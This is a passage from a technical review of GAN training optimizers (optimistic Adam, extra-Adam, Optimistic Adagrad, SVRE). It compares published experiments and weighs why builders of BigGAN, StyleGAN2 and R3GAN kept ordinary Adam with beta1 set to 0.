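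Daskalakis and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a WGAN-GP, a batch size of 64 and a modest convolutional network. They trained it with Adam and with optimistic Adam, using one and five discriminator steps for each. Optimistic Adam with one step had the best Inception score and reached high scores after very few epochs. Adam did poorly with one step and better with five, but still scored below one-step optimistic Adam. Optimistic Adam was worse with five steps than with one, as expected from the forecasting argument.

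They then ran the two best combinations again, 35 times each for 30 epochs, and plotted the range that held the middle 80% of the runs. Optimistic Adam with one discriminator step did better than Adam with five. No other image experiment in the four studies repeated its runs as many times. Taken at face value, the result also suggests that optimistic Adam saves computation, since it needed only a third as many gradients per generator update.

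Every run used the same learning rate, 0.0001, and the same beta1 and beta2. If these settings favoured either side, it was probably Adam's, because they came from Gulrajani and colleagues, who had trained with ordinary Adam and five discriminator steps. A more serious concern than the shared settings is that, at a beta1 of 0.5, the gain may come partly or wholly from dropping momentum.

### Scores after a search over settings

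When a comparison uses a fixed learning rate, Adam might have won with a better one. Gidel and colleagues addressed this with what they describe as an extensive search over Adam's settings for each optimizer. They allowed the generator and discriminator different learning rates, which they found quite important, and fixed beta1 at 0.5 and beta2 at 0.9 for all optimizers. They then ran each optimizer on CIFAR-10 for 500,000 generator updates with five random seeds.

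They compared extra-Adam, a variant that uses extrapolation from the past to reduce computation, and optimistic Adam with two ordinary baselines, simultaneous Adam and alternating Adam with five discriminator steps. Their main test used WGAN-GP with a ResNet, a deep network with shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. Each entry below gives the best score from each run, averaged over five runs, followed by the spread between runs.

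| Optimizer | IS, no averaging | IS, uniform average | IS, EMA | FID, no averaging | FID, uniform average | FID, EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 7.51 ± 0.17 | 7.68 ± 0.43 | 7.60 ± 0.17 | 23.74 ± 2.79 | 26.29 ± 5.56 | 21.89 ± 2.51 |
| Alternating Adam, five steps | 7.57 ± 0.02 | 8.01 ± 0.05 | 7.66 ± 0.03 | 21.65 ± 0.66 | 19.91 ± 0.43 | 20.69 ± 0.37 |
| Extra-Adam | 7.90 ± 0.11 | 8.47 ± 0.10 | 8.13 ± 0.07 | 19.42 ± 0.15 | 18.13 ± 0.51 | 16.78 ± 0.21 |
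| Extra-Adam, from the past | 7.84 ± 0.06 | 8.01 ± 0.09 | 7.99 ± 0.03 | 19.95 ± 0.38 | 22.45 ± 0.93 | 17.85 ± 0.40 |
| Optimistic Adam | 7.98 ± 0.08 | 8.18 ± 0.09 | 8.10 ± 0.06 | 18.88 ± 0.55 | 21.23 ± 1.19 | 16.91 ± 0.32 |

In the columns without averaging, which are the simplest to interpret, all three newer optimizers beat both baselines on both scores. Compared with alternating Adam, the stronger baseline, they improved Inception score by 0.27 to 0.41 and FID by 1.7 to 2.8. These gaps are at least two and a half times the spread between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Optimistic Adam performed best of the three, although it computes half as many gradients per update as standard extra-Adam.

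Extra-Adam with averaging gave the best results, an Inception score of 8.47 with a uniform average and an FID of 16.78 with an EMA. Ordinary Adam's best scores under any form of averaging were 8.01 and 19.91. Extra-Adam's best Inception score was therefore about 6% higher and its best FID about 16% lower, though part of its lead over Adam without averaging comes from the averaging. Neither form of averaging was best on both measures, since the uniform average had an FID of 18.13 and the EMA had an Inception score of 8.13. Gidel and colleagues suspect that uniform averaging makes the images slightly blurry, and that FID is more sensitive to blur.

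These results were strong for their time. The best published results on CIFAR-10 that Gidel and colleagues cite were an Inception score of 8.2 and an FID of 21.7, from the inventors of spectral normalization, a method of limiting the discriminator's slope. Extra-Adam's best Inception score was 3% higher, and its best FID was 23% lower. The networks and losses differed, so one cannot credit the whole difference to the optimizer. But the study's Adam baseline was also strong, which addresses a common suspicion that new optimizers win only against weak implementations of old ones. Alternating Adam with a uniform average already had a better FID than the best published result.

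A second experiment fit the theory's assumptions more closely. It used the simpler DCGAN network and the original WGAN with clipped weights, which is a true zero-sum game on a bounded region. Without averaging, standard extra-Adam had the highest Inception score, 6.38, compared with 6.05 for simultaneous Adam and 5.45 for alternating Adam. The two variants that require less computation scored slightly below simultaneous Adam. Standard extra-Adam also beat both Adam baselines in the game that practitioners preferred.

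### Larger steps and longer runs

People who train GANs may care more about how many runs fail than about the last few points of FID. Gidel and colleagues claim that extra-Adam has an advantage here too. They trained a DCGAN with the WGAN-GP loss, testing each optimizer at the same set of learning rates. The images from alternating Adam changed a great deal with the learning rate, while those from averaged extra-Adam stayed about the same, and extra-Adam degraded less at higher rates. They argue that this matters because less time tuning the optimizer leaves more time to tune everything else.

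The toy game makes the claim plausible. With plain gradients and simultaneous steps, the players spiral outward, and raising the step size η from 0.1 to 0.3 makes their squared distance from equilibrium grow by 9% per step instead of 1%. With extragradient, the same change makes the squared distance shrink by 8% per step instead of 1%, and convergence keeps getting faster until η reaches about 0.7. An optimizer that benefits from larger steps in the game's rotating directions should better tolerate a learning rate that is set too high.

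However, the experiment is narrower than the claim because it covered only one network and one loss. The side-by-side images also compare extra-Adam with averaging to Adam without averaging, and averaging alone would smooth out some of the disturbance that a large step causes. In this set-up, alternating Adam still had the higher peak score, although extra-Adam improved faster in wall-clock time.

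Peak scores are also limited because, although one would choose a generator to keep by its best point in a run, they leave out whatever happens afterwards, and the case for these methods is largely about that later behavior. An optimizer that reaches a good solution and then drifts away from it would still score well.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues tracked the scores throughout training. They trained a DCGAN with the WGAN-GP loss for 200,000 iterations, with one discriminator step per generator step and a learning rate of 0.0001, and averaged the CIFAR-10 curves over eight seeds. Adam with the extragradient step took some time to warm up, but then had better Inception scores and FIDs than ordinary Adam and was considerably more stable. Ordinary Adam improved at first but tended to get noticeably worse later in the run.

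They repeated the comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, reduced to the same 32 by 32 pixels. They printed samples from both optimizers side by side and judged the faces from the extragradient version to be consistently more faithful to the data. Readers can judge the samples for themselves, but without scores or a blind comparison, the CelebA result adds only a little to the CIFAR-10 curves.

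The late drop is nevertheless the result that best matches the original argument for optimism. In theory, ordinary training fails to settle and a look-ahead step corrects this, and the curves fit that pattern. The beta1 setting of zero also fits, since extra-Adam spirals inward in the xy game at that value but not at 0.5. The baseline weakens the comparison. Adam took one discriminator step per generator step, the schedule at which Daskalakis and colleagues had found it performed poorly, and most WGAN builders would have given the discriminator more steps. A falling score can also have causes other than circling.

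### Optimistic Adagrad and a larger network

By 2019 the case lacked only evidence from larger images, since CIFAR-10 images are just 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues tried to provide that evidence with Optimistic Adagrad, the only optimizer in this group with both adaptive step sizes and a convergence proof.

The first experiment used the network and penalty that Gulrajani and colleagues had used for WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10. It compared Optimistic Adagrad with two other optimizers, alternating Adam with five discriminator steps and an optimistic step that did not rescale the gradients. Each optimizer used whichever of five learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001 worked best at a batch size of 64, and kept that rate at batch sizes of 128 and 256. Optimistic Adagrad had the highest Inception score. Samples from early in training, after 8,000 gradient computations, showed the same order, with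 Optimistic Adagrad somewhat better than Adam and both far better than the optimistic step without rescaling. Optimism alone was thus no substitute for adaptive step sizes like Adam's, and combining the two worked best.

The proof offers an explanation for the last point, and Liu and colleagues checked it by measurement. Suppose that the accumulated gradient size in Optimistic Adagrad's denominator grows no faster than $k^{\alpha}$ after k steps. The number of steps that the method needs to bring the gradients down to a small size ε is then of order

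$$\epsilon^{-2/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the worst case, gradients never shrink, α is 0.5, and the bound is of order ε⁻⁴, so halving ε takes 16 times as many steps. Curves fitted to real training runs gave an α of about 0.2 for WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a WGAN on photographs of bedrooms. At those values, halving ε takes about 5.7 and 4.4 times as many steps, respectively.

Theorems about these optimizers rarely depend on a quantity that someone has measured in a working GAN, as this one does. The finding helps explain why an adaptive optimistic method beats a non-adaptive one, but it does not show whether optimism improves an optimizer that is already adaptive, such as Adam.

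For the larger test, Liu and colleagues trained a Self-Attention GAN on ImageNet. This design lets each region of an image use information from every other region, which helps the generator keep distant parts of an object consistent. Because of limited hardware, they used batches of 128 images, half the size used by the design's inventors. Optimistic Adagrad had a higher Inception score and a lower FID than simultaneous Adam, with both the official scoring code and an unofficial version. After 135,000 iterations, the difference was also clearly visible in the images.

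That result lacks the most important baseline, alternating Adam, which is normally used to train the Self-Attention GAN. Alternating Adam collapsed here at the standard learning rates, but Liu and colleagues say this does not count against it. The smaller batch called for different learning rates, and they expected alternating Adam to succeed with more tuning and a large enough budget. Their ImageNet experiment therefore shows that an optimistic method can train a large network, and that it can beat simultaneous Adam there at one pair of learning rates. It leaves open how the method compares with Adam as practitioners use it.

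### How theory papers use the results

Theorists soon began to cite these experiments as a reason to study the methods. In the introduction to a mainly mathematical paper, Mertikopoulos and colleagues credit Daskalakis and colleagues with showing that optimism succeeds in bilinear games where gradient descent fails, and say that the latter group "leveraged this theoretical result to improve the training of GANs". They are referring to the experiments on six-letter DNA sequences and on CIFAR-10, where performance was measured by Inception score.

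The sentence accurately describes what the earlier group reported, but it joins two separate results. The theorem covers the plain optimistic step with exact gradients, while the image result comes from optimistic Adam with a beta1 of 0.5. At that setting, the players in the xy game do not reach the equilibrium. A reader who knew only the citation would reasonably conclude that the mechanism in the theorem had produced the better images.

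Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe their experiments in similarly broad terms. They write that their results predict significant gains from adding an extragradient step to optimizers such as Adam, and that tests in "a wide array of GAN models" confirm this. The tests consist of the grid of 16 clusters and a DCGAN trained on two sets of 32-by-32 images.

Liu and colleagues instead focus on explaining the success of Adam, which they call the standard choice for training GANs, and ask why adaptive methods do so much better there than non-adaptive ones. They consider the two papers that introduced optimistic Adam and extra-Adam the closest to their own because both deal with GAN training, but point out that the proofs in them cover only bilinear or monotone games. They thus present theory as lagging behind practice. Another reason they give for using the optimistic step is that it takes less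 computation, which matters because each gradient in a GAN is computationally demanding.

The claim that optimistic and extragradient methods perform better on GANs therefore rests on a fairly small set of experiments. All four groups trained some form of WGAN on CIFAR-10. They tested at least five different algorithms under two names, with beta1 at 0 in some cases and 0.5 in others. The only scored comparison on images larger than 32 by 32 pixels used the Self-Attention GAN. The agreement among the groups is evidence that something in these optimizers helps a WGAN on small images. It is weaker evidence of what helps, because in the image experiments the groups measured the quality of the samples and not the motion of the weights.

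## The case for keeping ordinary Adam

Nearly all the favourable evidence came from the optimizers' inventors and from theorists working on related methods. The builders of the best-known image GANs kept training with Adam, both in those years and later. Gidel, one of extra-Adam's inventors, conceded this in a 2022 seminar talk, *Can we optimize and learn in nonconvex-nonconcave game?*, listing eight record-setting GAN papers from 2017 to 2020 that all used Adam. Gidel also said that the "principled" methods, including extra-Adam and optimistic Adam, work only on top of Adam. In the slides, Gidel called it an inconvenient truth that plain gradient training of GANs fails as optimization but succeeds as learning.

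Practitioners who kept Adam could argue that Adam without momentum, combined with averaged weights and a good loss, already produced excellent images. They could also argue that further work on the loss, the network and the batch size would improve results more than a new optimizer. Neither argument required them to believe that look-ahead steps do harm.

### Adam without momentum

Three GAN designs from 2018 to 2025 show what builders chose. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced SN-GAN, which limits the discriminator's slope by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) applied the same normalization to both the generator and the discriminator of BigGAN, then the largest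 GAN anyone had tried to train. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) stripped down StyleGAN2, a popular generator of realistic faces, and rebuilt it from modern parts as R3GAN.

| | SN-GAN (ResNet version) | BigGAN | R3GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam | Adam | Adam |
| beta1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| beta2 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.9, rising to 0.99 |
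| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0002 (discriminator), 0.00005 (generator) | 0.0002, falling to 0.00005 |
| Loss | hinge | hinge | relativistic, with two gradient penalties |

StyleGAN2 also used a beta1 of 0. Huang and colleagues took their optimizer settings from it, and they list this value among the features that separate even their stripped-down version of StyleGAN2 from the early DCGAN. *Dissecting adaptive methods in GANs* (Jelassi, Dobre and colleagues, 2022) cites the work on StyleGAN2 and BigGAN for the observation that almost no momentum works best for many popular designs. SN-GAN's smaller networks, however, used a beta1 of 0.5 in five of the six configurations tested and 0.9 in the sixth.

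If optimistic Adam's gains at a beta1 of 0.5 came largely from cancelling momentum, builders who had already turned momentum off by setting beta1 to 0 may have had most of the benefit without changing the optimizer. Some BigGAN experiments also suggest that momentum could destabilize large-scale training. Brock and colleagues resumed training from checkpoints saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse, with one setting changed. Raising the momentum caused immediate collapse, while other changes to beta1 and beta2 tended to make no difference.

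GAN developers disagreed more about the number of discriminator steps. The ResNet version of SN-GAN was trained with five for each generator step. Brock and colleagues tried one to six and found that two worked best, for a total of three gradient evaluations per generator update.

BigGAN and R3GAN both generate images with an EMA of the generator's weights. BigGAN used a decay rate of 0.9999, which would shrink the 63-step orbit of the xy game to about a thousandth of its radius. If a real generator circled a good solution at a similar speed, averaging would remove almost all of the motion from the final network without extra gradient computations. An optimizer that stopped the circling would then improve little, except where the circling also disrupted training.

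### Where the better images came from

SN-GAN was an early example of a large gain from changing the discriminator and the loss. Its experiments compared several methods of controlling the discriminator in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using Adam throughout and reporting each method's best configuration. Spectral normalization lowered the FID from WGAN-GP's 40.2 to 29.3, and switching to the hinge loss lowered it further to 25.5. The hinge loss does not reward the discriminator for pushing its score for a real image above 1 or its score for a fake below −1, so images that it already classifies confidently contribute nothing to its gradient.

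Spectral normalization also made training less sensitive to the optimizer's settings. WGAN-GP failed to produce good generators when the learning rate and momentum were high, while SN-GAN performed fairly well. Gidel and colleagues claimed tolerance of high learning rates as an advantage of extra-Adam and demonstrated it with the WGAN-GP loss. Spectral normalization could provide some of the same tolerance, and it takes much less computation than the gradient penalty it replaces.

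BigGAN's gains came mostly from larger batches and wider layers. Brock and colleagues started from the Self-Attention GAN, which had an FID of 18.65 on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. Raising the batch size from 256 to 2,048 images brought the FID to 12.39, and making each layer 50% wider brought it to 9.54. Three smaller changes to the network and its regularization took it to 8.51. Over these changes, the Inception score rose from 52.5 to 99.3. They conjecture that a larger batch helps because it covers more of the variety in the data, giving both networks better gradients.

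They also tried the Wasserstein loss, which was used in most of the work supporting optimistic and extragradient methods. Even with gradient penalties and a brief retuning of the optimizer, their models did not train stably with it for more than a few thousand iterations. They had stopped using that loss, so an improvement to WGAN training was of limited use to them.

R3GAN gives the clearest breakdown because Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2 and changed one group of features at a time. They trained each version on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels until the discriminator had seen 5 million real images. They kept the networks roughly the same size and changed only one optimizer setting, lowering the learning rate once they had removed StyleGAN2's scaling trick.

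| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| The same, with the new loss | 11.65 |
| The same, with a modern ResNet design | 9.95 |
| The same, with wider, grouped layers (R3GAN) | 7.05 |

At this stage R3GAN was only 6% better than StyleGAN2, although it was much simpler. Huang and colleagues then tuned its settings and trained it on 200 million images, 40 times as many as before. It reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, so the often-quoted gap between those figures includes the effect of tuning R3GAN's training schedule. Huang and colleagues also didn't repeat any runs, because a single run could take weeks. Still, in the breakdown, changing the network alone lowered the FID from 11.65 to 7.05, with Adam unchanged.

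The new loss improved the FID only slightly in that sequence, but Huang and colleagues say it made training stable enough for the later changes. It is relativistic, meaning that the discriminator D scores each fake from the generator G in comparison with a real image x:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z))-D(x)\big)\big], \qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$$

Each real image serves as a separate standard of comparison, so the generator can't succeed by moving every fake just past a single boundary between real and fake. R3GAN combines the R1 penalty with a matching one, R2, which flattens the discriminator's slope at generated images.

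In a test on stacked handwritten digits, which form 1,000 equally common combinations, training with R1 alone soon diverged under both the classic and the relativistic loss. Adding the second penalty made training stable, and the generator then produced 693 of the combinations under the classic loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic one.

Huang and colleagues also proved that plain gradient training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. The xy game shows why a penalty on only one player can be enough. Subtracting $\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$ from the product pulls the second player towards zero and leaves the first player's loss unchanged. For c below 2, simultaneous steps then multiply the squared distance from equilibrium, on average, by

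$$1-\eta c+\eta^2$$

At η = 0.1 and c = 0.5 this factor is 0.96, so ordinary gradient steps with the penalty converge faster than extragradient steps without it, for which the factor is 0.99. But the theorem doesn't cover Adam or the start of training, and it applies to R1 alone, which failed on the stacked digits.

The next table compares these changes with a change of optimizer by adding the result for extra-Adam without averaging from Gidel and colleagues' ResNet experiment. The percentages are only a rough guide, since the datasets differ and an FID of 10 is harder to improve than one of 40.

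| Change | FID before | FID after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP to spectral normalization and hinge loss | 40.2 | 25.5 | 37% |
| BigGAN: eight times the batch size | 18.65 | 12.39 | 34% |
| BigGAN: 50% wider layers | 12.39 | 9.54 | 23% |
| R3GAN: new loss | 12.46 | 11.65 | 7% |
| R3GAN: new network | 11.65 | 7.05 | 40% |
| Alternating Adam to extra-Adam | 21.65 | 19.42 | 10% |

In most of these comparisons, extra-Adam brings a smaller gain than changes to the loss, batch size or network, but the gain isn't negligible, and builders might have been able to combine it with those changes. The table explains why they tried the other changes first, but it does not show that a better optimizer would have been useless to them.

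By 2025, other changes to GANs had together produced far larger gains than the optimizers' inventors had reported. R3GAN reached an FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10, whereas extra-Adam's best was 16.78. Much of that difference is unrelated to the optimizer, since R3GAN also uses class labels and altered copies of the training images.

### Extra-Adam with both gradients counted

The most direct evidence against extra-Adam came from researchers who wanted the extragradient method to work. Mishchenko and colleagues thought that the usual noisy version had a flaw, because it computes the trial step and the real step on different batches of data. The method's appeal is that it approximates an implicit step. With a single fixed gradient function, the approximation is good: if gradients change by at most L times the distance moved, and a step of size η starts from x, then

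$$\|w-z\|\le \eta^2L^2\,\|w-x\|$$

where w is the end of the implicit step and z the end of the extragradient step. With two different batches, the trial step anticipates a gradient that the second batch doesn't supply, so the result need not resemble an implicit step for either batch. Their solution is to use the same batch twice.

A noisy version of the xy game shows the difference. Suppose that each batch presents the players with the game bxy, where b is 3 or −1 with equal probability, so that the average game is xy. The expected factor by which one extragradient step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium is

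$$1+\eta^2(v-m^2)+\eta^4 s^2 \quad\text{with two batches},$$

$$1-\eta^2 s+\eta^4\,\mathbb{E}[b^4] \quad\text{with one batch}$$

where m = 1 is the mean of b, v = 4 its variance and s = 5 the mean of its square. At η = 0.1 the factor is 1.03 with two batches and 0.95 with one. With two batches the expected squared distance grows at every step size, because the variance exceeds the square of the mean. Mishchenko and colleagues saw the same pattern in random bilinear games with 200 dimensions. When noise remained even at the equilibrium, theirs was the only method tested that did not diverge.

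The advantage faded when Mishchenko and colleagues trained neural networks. On a mixture of four Gaussian clusters, same-batch extragradient and ordinary gradient steps gave almost identical results, though they advise interpreting all results on that problem cautiously. On larger datasets, extragradient steps without Adam's rescaling did not perform very well, so they switched to extra-Adam.

One experiment compared extra-Adam with Adam on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing. Both networks were simple feedforward networks that received each picture's class as an input. The experiment used a batch size of 64, a beta1 of 0.5, a beta2 of 0.999, three pairs of learning rates and three random seeds. Each extra-Adam step counted as two iterations because it computes two gradients. By this count, extra-Adam was slower than Adam.

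This is a fair way to account for the computation, but the rest of the comparison is weak. It uses only three seeds and relies on the two networks' losses, which Mishchenko and colleagues themselves call an ambiguous basis for comparing methods. The beta1 setting is a bigger problem. They say that setting beta1 to 0 is important for the extra step to have an impact, which agrees with the calculation for the xy game, where extra-Adam spirals inward with beta1 at 0 and slowly outward at 0.5. The Fashion-MNIST experiment therefore tested extra-Adam at a setting where the extra gradient had little chance of helping enough to justify the added computation.

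Their second comparison trained a Self-Attention GAN on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, for two passes through the data. They computed the Inception score every 50 iterations, averaged it over five runs, and printed samples from each optimizer at its three best learning rates. They name no winner and describe the overall message of their GAN experiments as "very vague". The comparison adds little to the case for either optimizer because the training was short and the Inception score, which depends on ImageNet's categories, is a doubtful measure for faces.

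Mishchenko and colleagues suspect that Adam was faster partly because a GAN has more specific structure than the general class of games for which the extragradient method was designed. The generator and the discriminator have different jobs and may need different treatment, but Extra-Adam gives both the same correction. The researchers point to two earlier methods that treated the networks differently. One used negative momentum, which pushes against the previous step, on the discriminator only and kept ordinary momentum on the generator. The other took extra look-ahead steps for just one network.

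They also trained an image classifier, a single network with no adversary, and found that extragradient steps were slower than ordinary gradient steps and led to lower final accuracy. If much of a GAN's training resembles ordinary minimisation, the second gradient computed in each extragradient step may often be wasted there too. That would fit their guess, but they didn't test it.

### Why builders did not switch

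Builders of large GANs have seldom explained why they chose their optimizer, so most accounts of their reasons are inferences. Huang and colleagues come closest to an explanation. They acknowledge that negative momentum can improve GAN training dynamics, but decided against it because the best amount is "another challenging hyperparameter". They used no momentum at all. Negative momentum and the optimistic step are different remedies for circling, but the objection probably applies to other new optimizers too. A builder who has tuned Adam's learning rates for months would have to tune them again, without knowing whether the new optimizer would still help.

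Extra-Adam computes two gradients per update where Adam computes one, and Mishchenko and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown. R3GAN's FFHQ model took about three weeks to train on eight GPUs, so the same number of extra-Adam updates would have taken nearly six. But the extra computation alone can't explain why builders kept Adam. Brock and colleagues doubled BigGAN's batch size from 512 to 1,024, which doubled the computation per update and improved FID by only 3%. Doubling it again improved FID by 17%. Builders were evidently willing to use more computation for gains of roughly the size that extra-Adam promised.

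A larger batch can be split across more processors running in parallel, but the two gradients in an extra-Adam step must be computed in sequence because the second depends on the result of the first. Doubling the hardware therefore offsets the delay from a larger batch much more easily than the delay from an extragradient step. This may have mattered to groups with many processors, although none of them gave it as a reason for keeping ordinary Adam.

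Builders may have passed over optimistic Adam because there was no evidence for it on large models and because turning momentum off had probably already helped. Both explanations are inferences, but they are better than the alternatives. Extra computation doesn't explain the choice, since optimistic Adam computes no more gradients than Adam. Its additional memory, about 0.63 gigabytes for a BigGAN with 158 million weights, isn't a convincing explanation either.

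A lack of library support may have discouraged some people from using these optimizers at first. Optimistic Adam fits into an ordinary training loop, but extra-Adam's trial step is awkward to add to code that alternates between the networks. Lack of library support is a weak explanation for recent choices, though, because Optax, Flux and Cooper now each include one of the two optimizers. Even before that, a large laboratory could have written either one in a few dozen lines.

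The move to diffusion models came too late to explain why GAN researchers first kept Adam. BigGAN appeared in 2018 and StyleGAN2 by 2020, when GANs were still the leading image generators, and both used Adam. The move did later reduce the incentive to improve GAN optimizers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps by minimising a single loss, with no opposing network. Huang and colleagues say that the reputation of GANs for being hard to train did lasting damage to research on them.

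Adversarial losses remain useful because a GAN produces an image in a single pass through the network. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN had an FID of 2.09 with one pass, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, had 2.23 with 79. Developers also use adversarial losses to distil diffusion models into faster versions that need only a few steps, with a discriminator scoring their images. These generators usually start from a trained diffusion model instead of random weights, so results from GANs trained from scratch are only an indirect guide to which optimizer would work best for them.

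### The reply that nobody tested the methods at scale

Supporters of optimistic and extragradient methods can answer that builders' use of Adam reflects habit rather than experiment. Builders inherited Adam, tuned their systems around it and published whatever worked. If no one tried extra-Adam on BigGAN or StyleGAN2, the success of those systems doesn't show whether extra-Adam would have improved them.

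The published record mostly supports this. Brock and colleagues list a dozen or so techniques that failed to help BigGAN, such as gradient clipping and moving the attention block, but the list includes neither an optimistic nor an extragradient step. They had a strong reason to try one, because their models collapsed abruptly and the standard remedies reduced image quality. The images went from best to worst within a few hundred iterations. An R1 penalty at its usual strength prevented the collapse but cut the Inception score by 45%, and even a penalty a tenth as strong cut it by 20%. They ended up letting the models collapse and using the networks saved shortly before.

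It is not obvious that a look-ahead step would have prevented the collapse in BigGAN, which looked quite different from slow circling. When Brock and colleagues froze the generator just before a collapse, the discriminator stayed stable. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed at once. Rotation between the two players cannot explain that second collapse, because a frozen discriminator does not move. The experiment suggests that the generator was exploiting a discriminator that adapted too slowly, a problem that a faster or stronger discriminator might address more directly. But giving the discriminator more steps or lowering the generator's learning rate only delayed the collapse, and it hindered further progress.

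The main large test in the methods' favour is the Self-Attention GAN that Liu and colleagues trained on ImageNet, but it lacked a working version of the usual baseline, alternating Adam. In *Clipped Stochastic Methods for Variational Inequalities with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Gorbunov, Danilova and colleagues (2022) later compared methods that used gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, instead of Adam's rescaling. On CIFAR-10 with a WGAN-GP and clipping, ordinary simultaneous steps reached an FID of 19.7, better than the 25.3 reached by extragradient steps. They tested only the ordinary steps on StyleGAN2, because these had generally done best and because StyleGAN2 takes a lot of compute to train. The resulting faces were recognisable, but their FID of 72.7 was far worse than Adam's.

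In that study, Gidel and co-authors acknowledge that Adam-based methods work better in practice than plain extragradient steps. They did not test extra-Adam, which includes Adam's rescaling, so the concession does not cover it. Even so, it shows how the testing gap persisted. Extragradient steps had to do well on small images before anyone would pay for a large run, and here they lost to a simpler method at that stage.

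Supporters are right that extra-Adam and optimistic Adam never had a full test on the systems where builders kept Adam. Without one, it is unclear how well they would have done, and a builder has little reason to switch. A convincing test would start from a system like R3GAN, keep its loss, averaging and beta1 of 0, and change only the optimizer. Optimistic Adam would be the natural first candidate because it needs no extra gradient computations and, at that beta1, applies its correction in full.

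## The case that gradient noise is the larger obstacle

A third view is that GANs do circle and extragradient steps can stop the circling, but that these steps fail when each gradient comes from a small batch of data. Chavdarova, Gidel and two colleagues argued this in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019). Gidel had helped to invent extra-Adam, so he was criticising a method he favoured.

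Noise does more harm in a game than in ordinary minimisation. When a single player minimises x² + y², the exact gradient step points straight at the minimum, so a moderately noisy step still brings the player closer unless the player is already near it. In the xy game, the exact step is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, so noise can easily turn it outward. An extragradient step does move inward, but at a step size of 0.1 it shrinks the squared distance to the equilibrium by only 1%, so a small error can cancel the gain.

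### A game that small batches break

To show that noise can defeat the extragradient method completely, the four researchers combined many xy games into one. Each player controls n numbers, and data point i supplies only the product of the players' i-th numbers:

$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i y_i$$

A batch therefore gives gradients only for the coordinates it contains. An extragradient update draws one batch for the trial step and another for the real step. A coordinate that is missing from the second batch doesn't move. A coordinate in both batches gets a proper extragradient step, which multiplies its squared distance from zero by 1 − η² + η⁴. But if a coordinate is only in the second batch, the trial step has not moved it, so the real step is a plain gradient step and multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². If each batch contains a fraction p of the data, the expected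 factor is

$$1+p\,\eta^2\,(1-2p+p\,\eta^2)$$

When p is one half or less, this exceeds 1 at every step size. The players move away from the equilibrium unless each batch holds more than half of the dataset.

With 100 data points, batches of one and a step size of 0.1, the extragradient method's trial step almost always moves the wrong coordinate. The method doubles the computation, yet over 100 updates the expected squared distance still grows by 0.98%, compared with 1.00% for plain gradient steps.

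For CIFAR-10, a batch of more than half the dataset would contain over 25,000 images, whereas GAN experiments on it typically use batches of 64 or 128. But unlike the data points in this game, nearly every real image affects nearly every weight of a network, so a trial step on one batch usually carries some information about the next. Noise can provably break the extragradient method in this game, but we can't infer from that how much damage it does in a GAN.

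Using the same batch for both steps, as Mishchenko and colleagues proposed, would also work here. Every coordinate in the batch would then get a proper extragradient step, and the players would converge at any batch size. The researchers' own experiment was harder because they added random linear terms to each of 100 data points, which makes the batch gradients noisy even at the equilibrium. All the methods that Gidel and colleagues had compared on bilinear games diverged in this experiment.

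This doesn't contradict Gidel and colleagues' theorem for noisy gradients, which assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region. The players spiral outward until they reach the edge of that region, then circle along it. Their average over time still converges, but it can take longer in a larger region.

### Subtracting the noise

The researchers' solution was stochastic variance-reduced extragradient (SVRE). It adds to the extragradient method a technique that other researchers had developed for minimising a single loss. One round works as follows:

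1. Save a snapshot of both networks, and compute each network's gradient μ at the snapshot over the whole dataset.
2. Draw a batch B and compute its gradient twice, at the current weights and at the snapshot.
3. Combine the three gradients into a corrected one, and take the trial step with it.
4. Draw a new batch, compute a corrected gradient at the trial weights in the same way, and apply it from the starting weights.
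5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for about one pass through the data, then return to step 1.

The corrected gradient at weights ω, with ω^S for the snapshot, is

$$d_B(\omega)=g_B(\omega)-g_B(\omega^S)+\mu$$

The first two terms average, over all possible batches, to the true change in the gradient since the snapshot, so the corrected gradient is right on average. It is also less noisy, because a batch with an unusually large gradient at the current weights probably has one at the nearby snapshot too, and the subtraction removes most of the excess. The correction removes less noise as the networks move away from the snapshot, so SVRE keeps taking new snapshots.

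A pass over the data with SVRE requires five times as much computation as one with ordinary gradient steps. Each update needs four batch gradients per network, two for the extrapolation step and two for the update step, and the full gradient at the snapshot adds the equivalent of one more. In the experiments on deep networks, however, SVRE used one discriminator step per generator step, for a total of ten gradient evaluations per generator update, while Extra-Adam needed five discriminator steps to perform well, for a total of twelve.

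SVRE uses a constant step size instead of Adam, with which it combines badly. As SVRE reduces the gradient noise, Adam's denominator shrinks, so the steps can become far too large. "Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient" reports mixed results with a modified version of Adam that prevents this.

The convergence proof for SVRE covers only strongly monotone games, which excludes both GANs and the game that motivated the method. In the inventors' tests on that game, however, only SVRE and its variants converged. A GAN also lacks a finite dataset on the generator's side, because the generator's random inputs are unlimited. The inventors tried drawing new inputs throughout training, fixing a set for each pass, and fixing one set for all of training, and they noticed no important difference.

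### Fewer collapses, but not always better images

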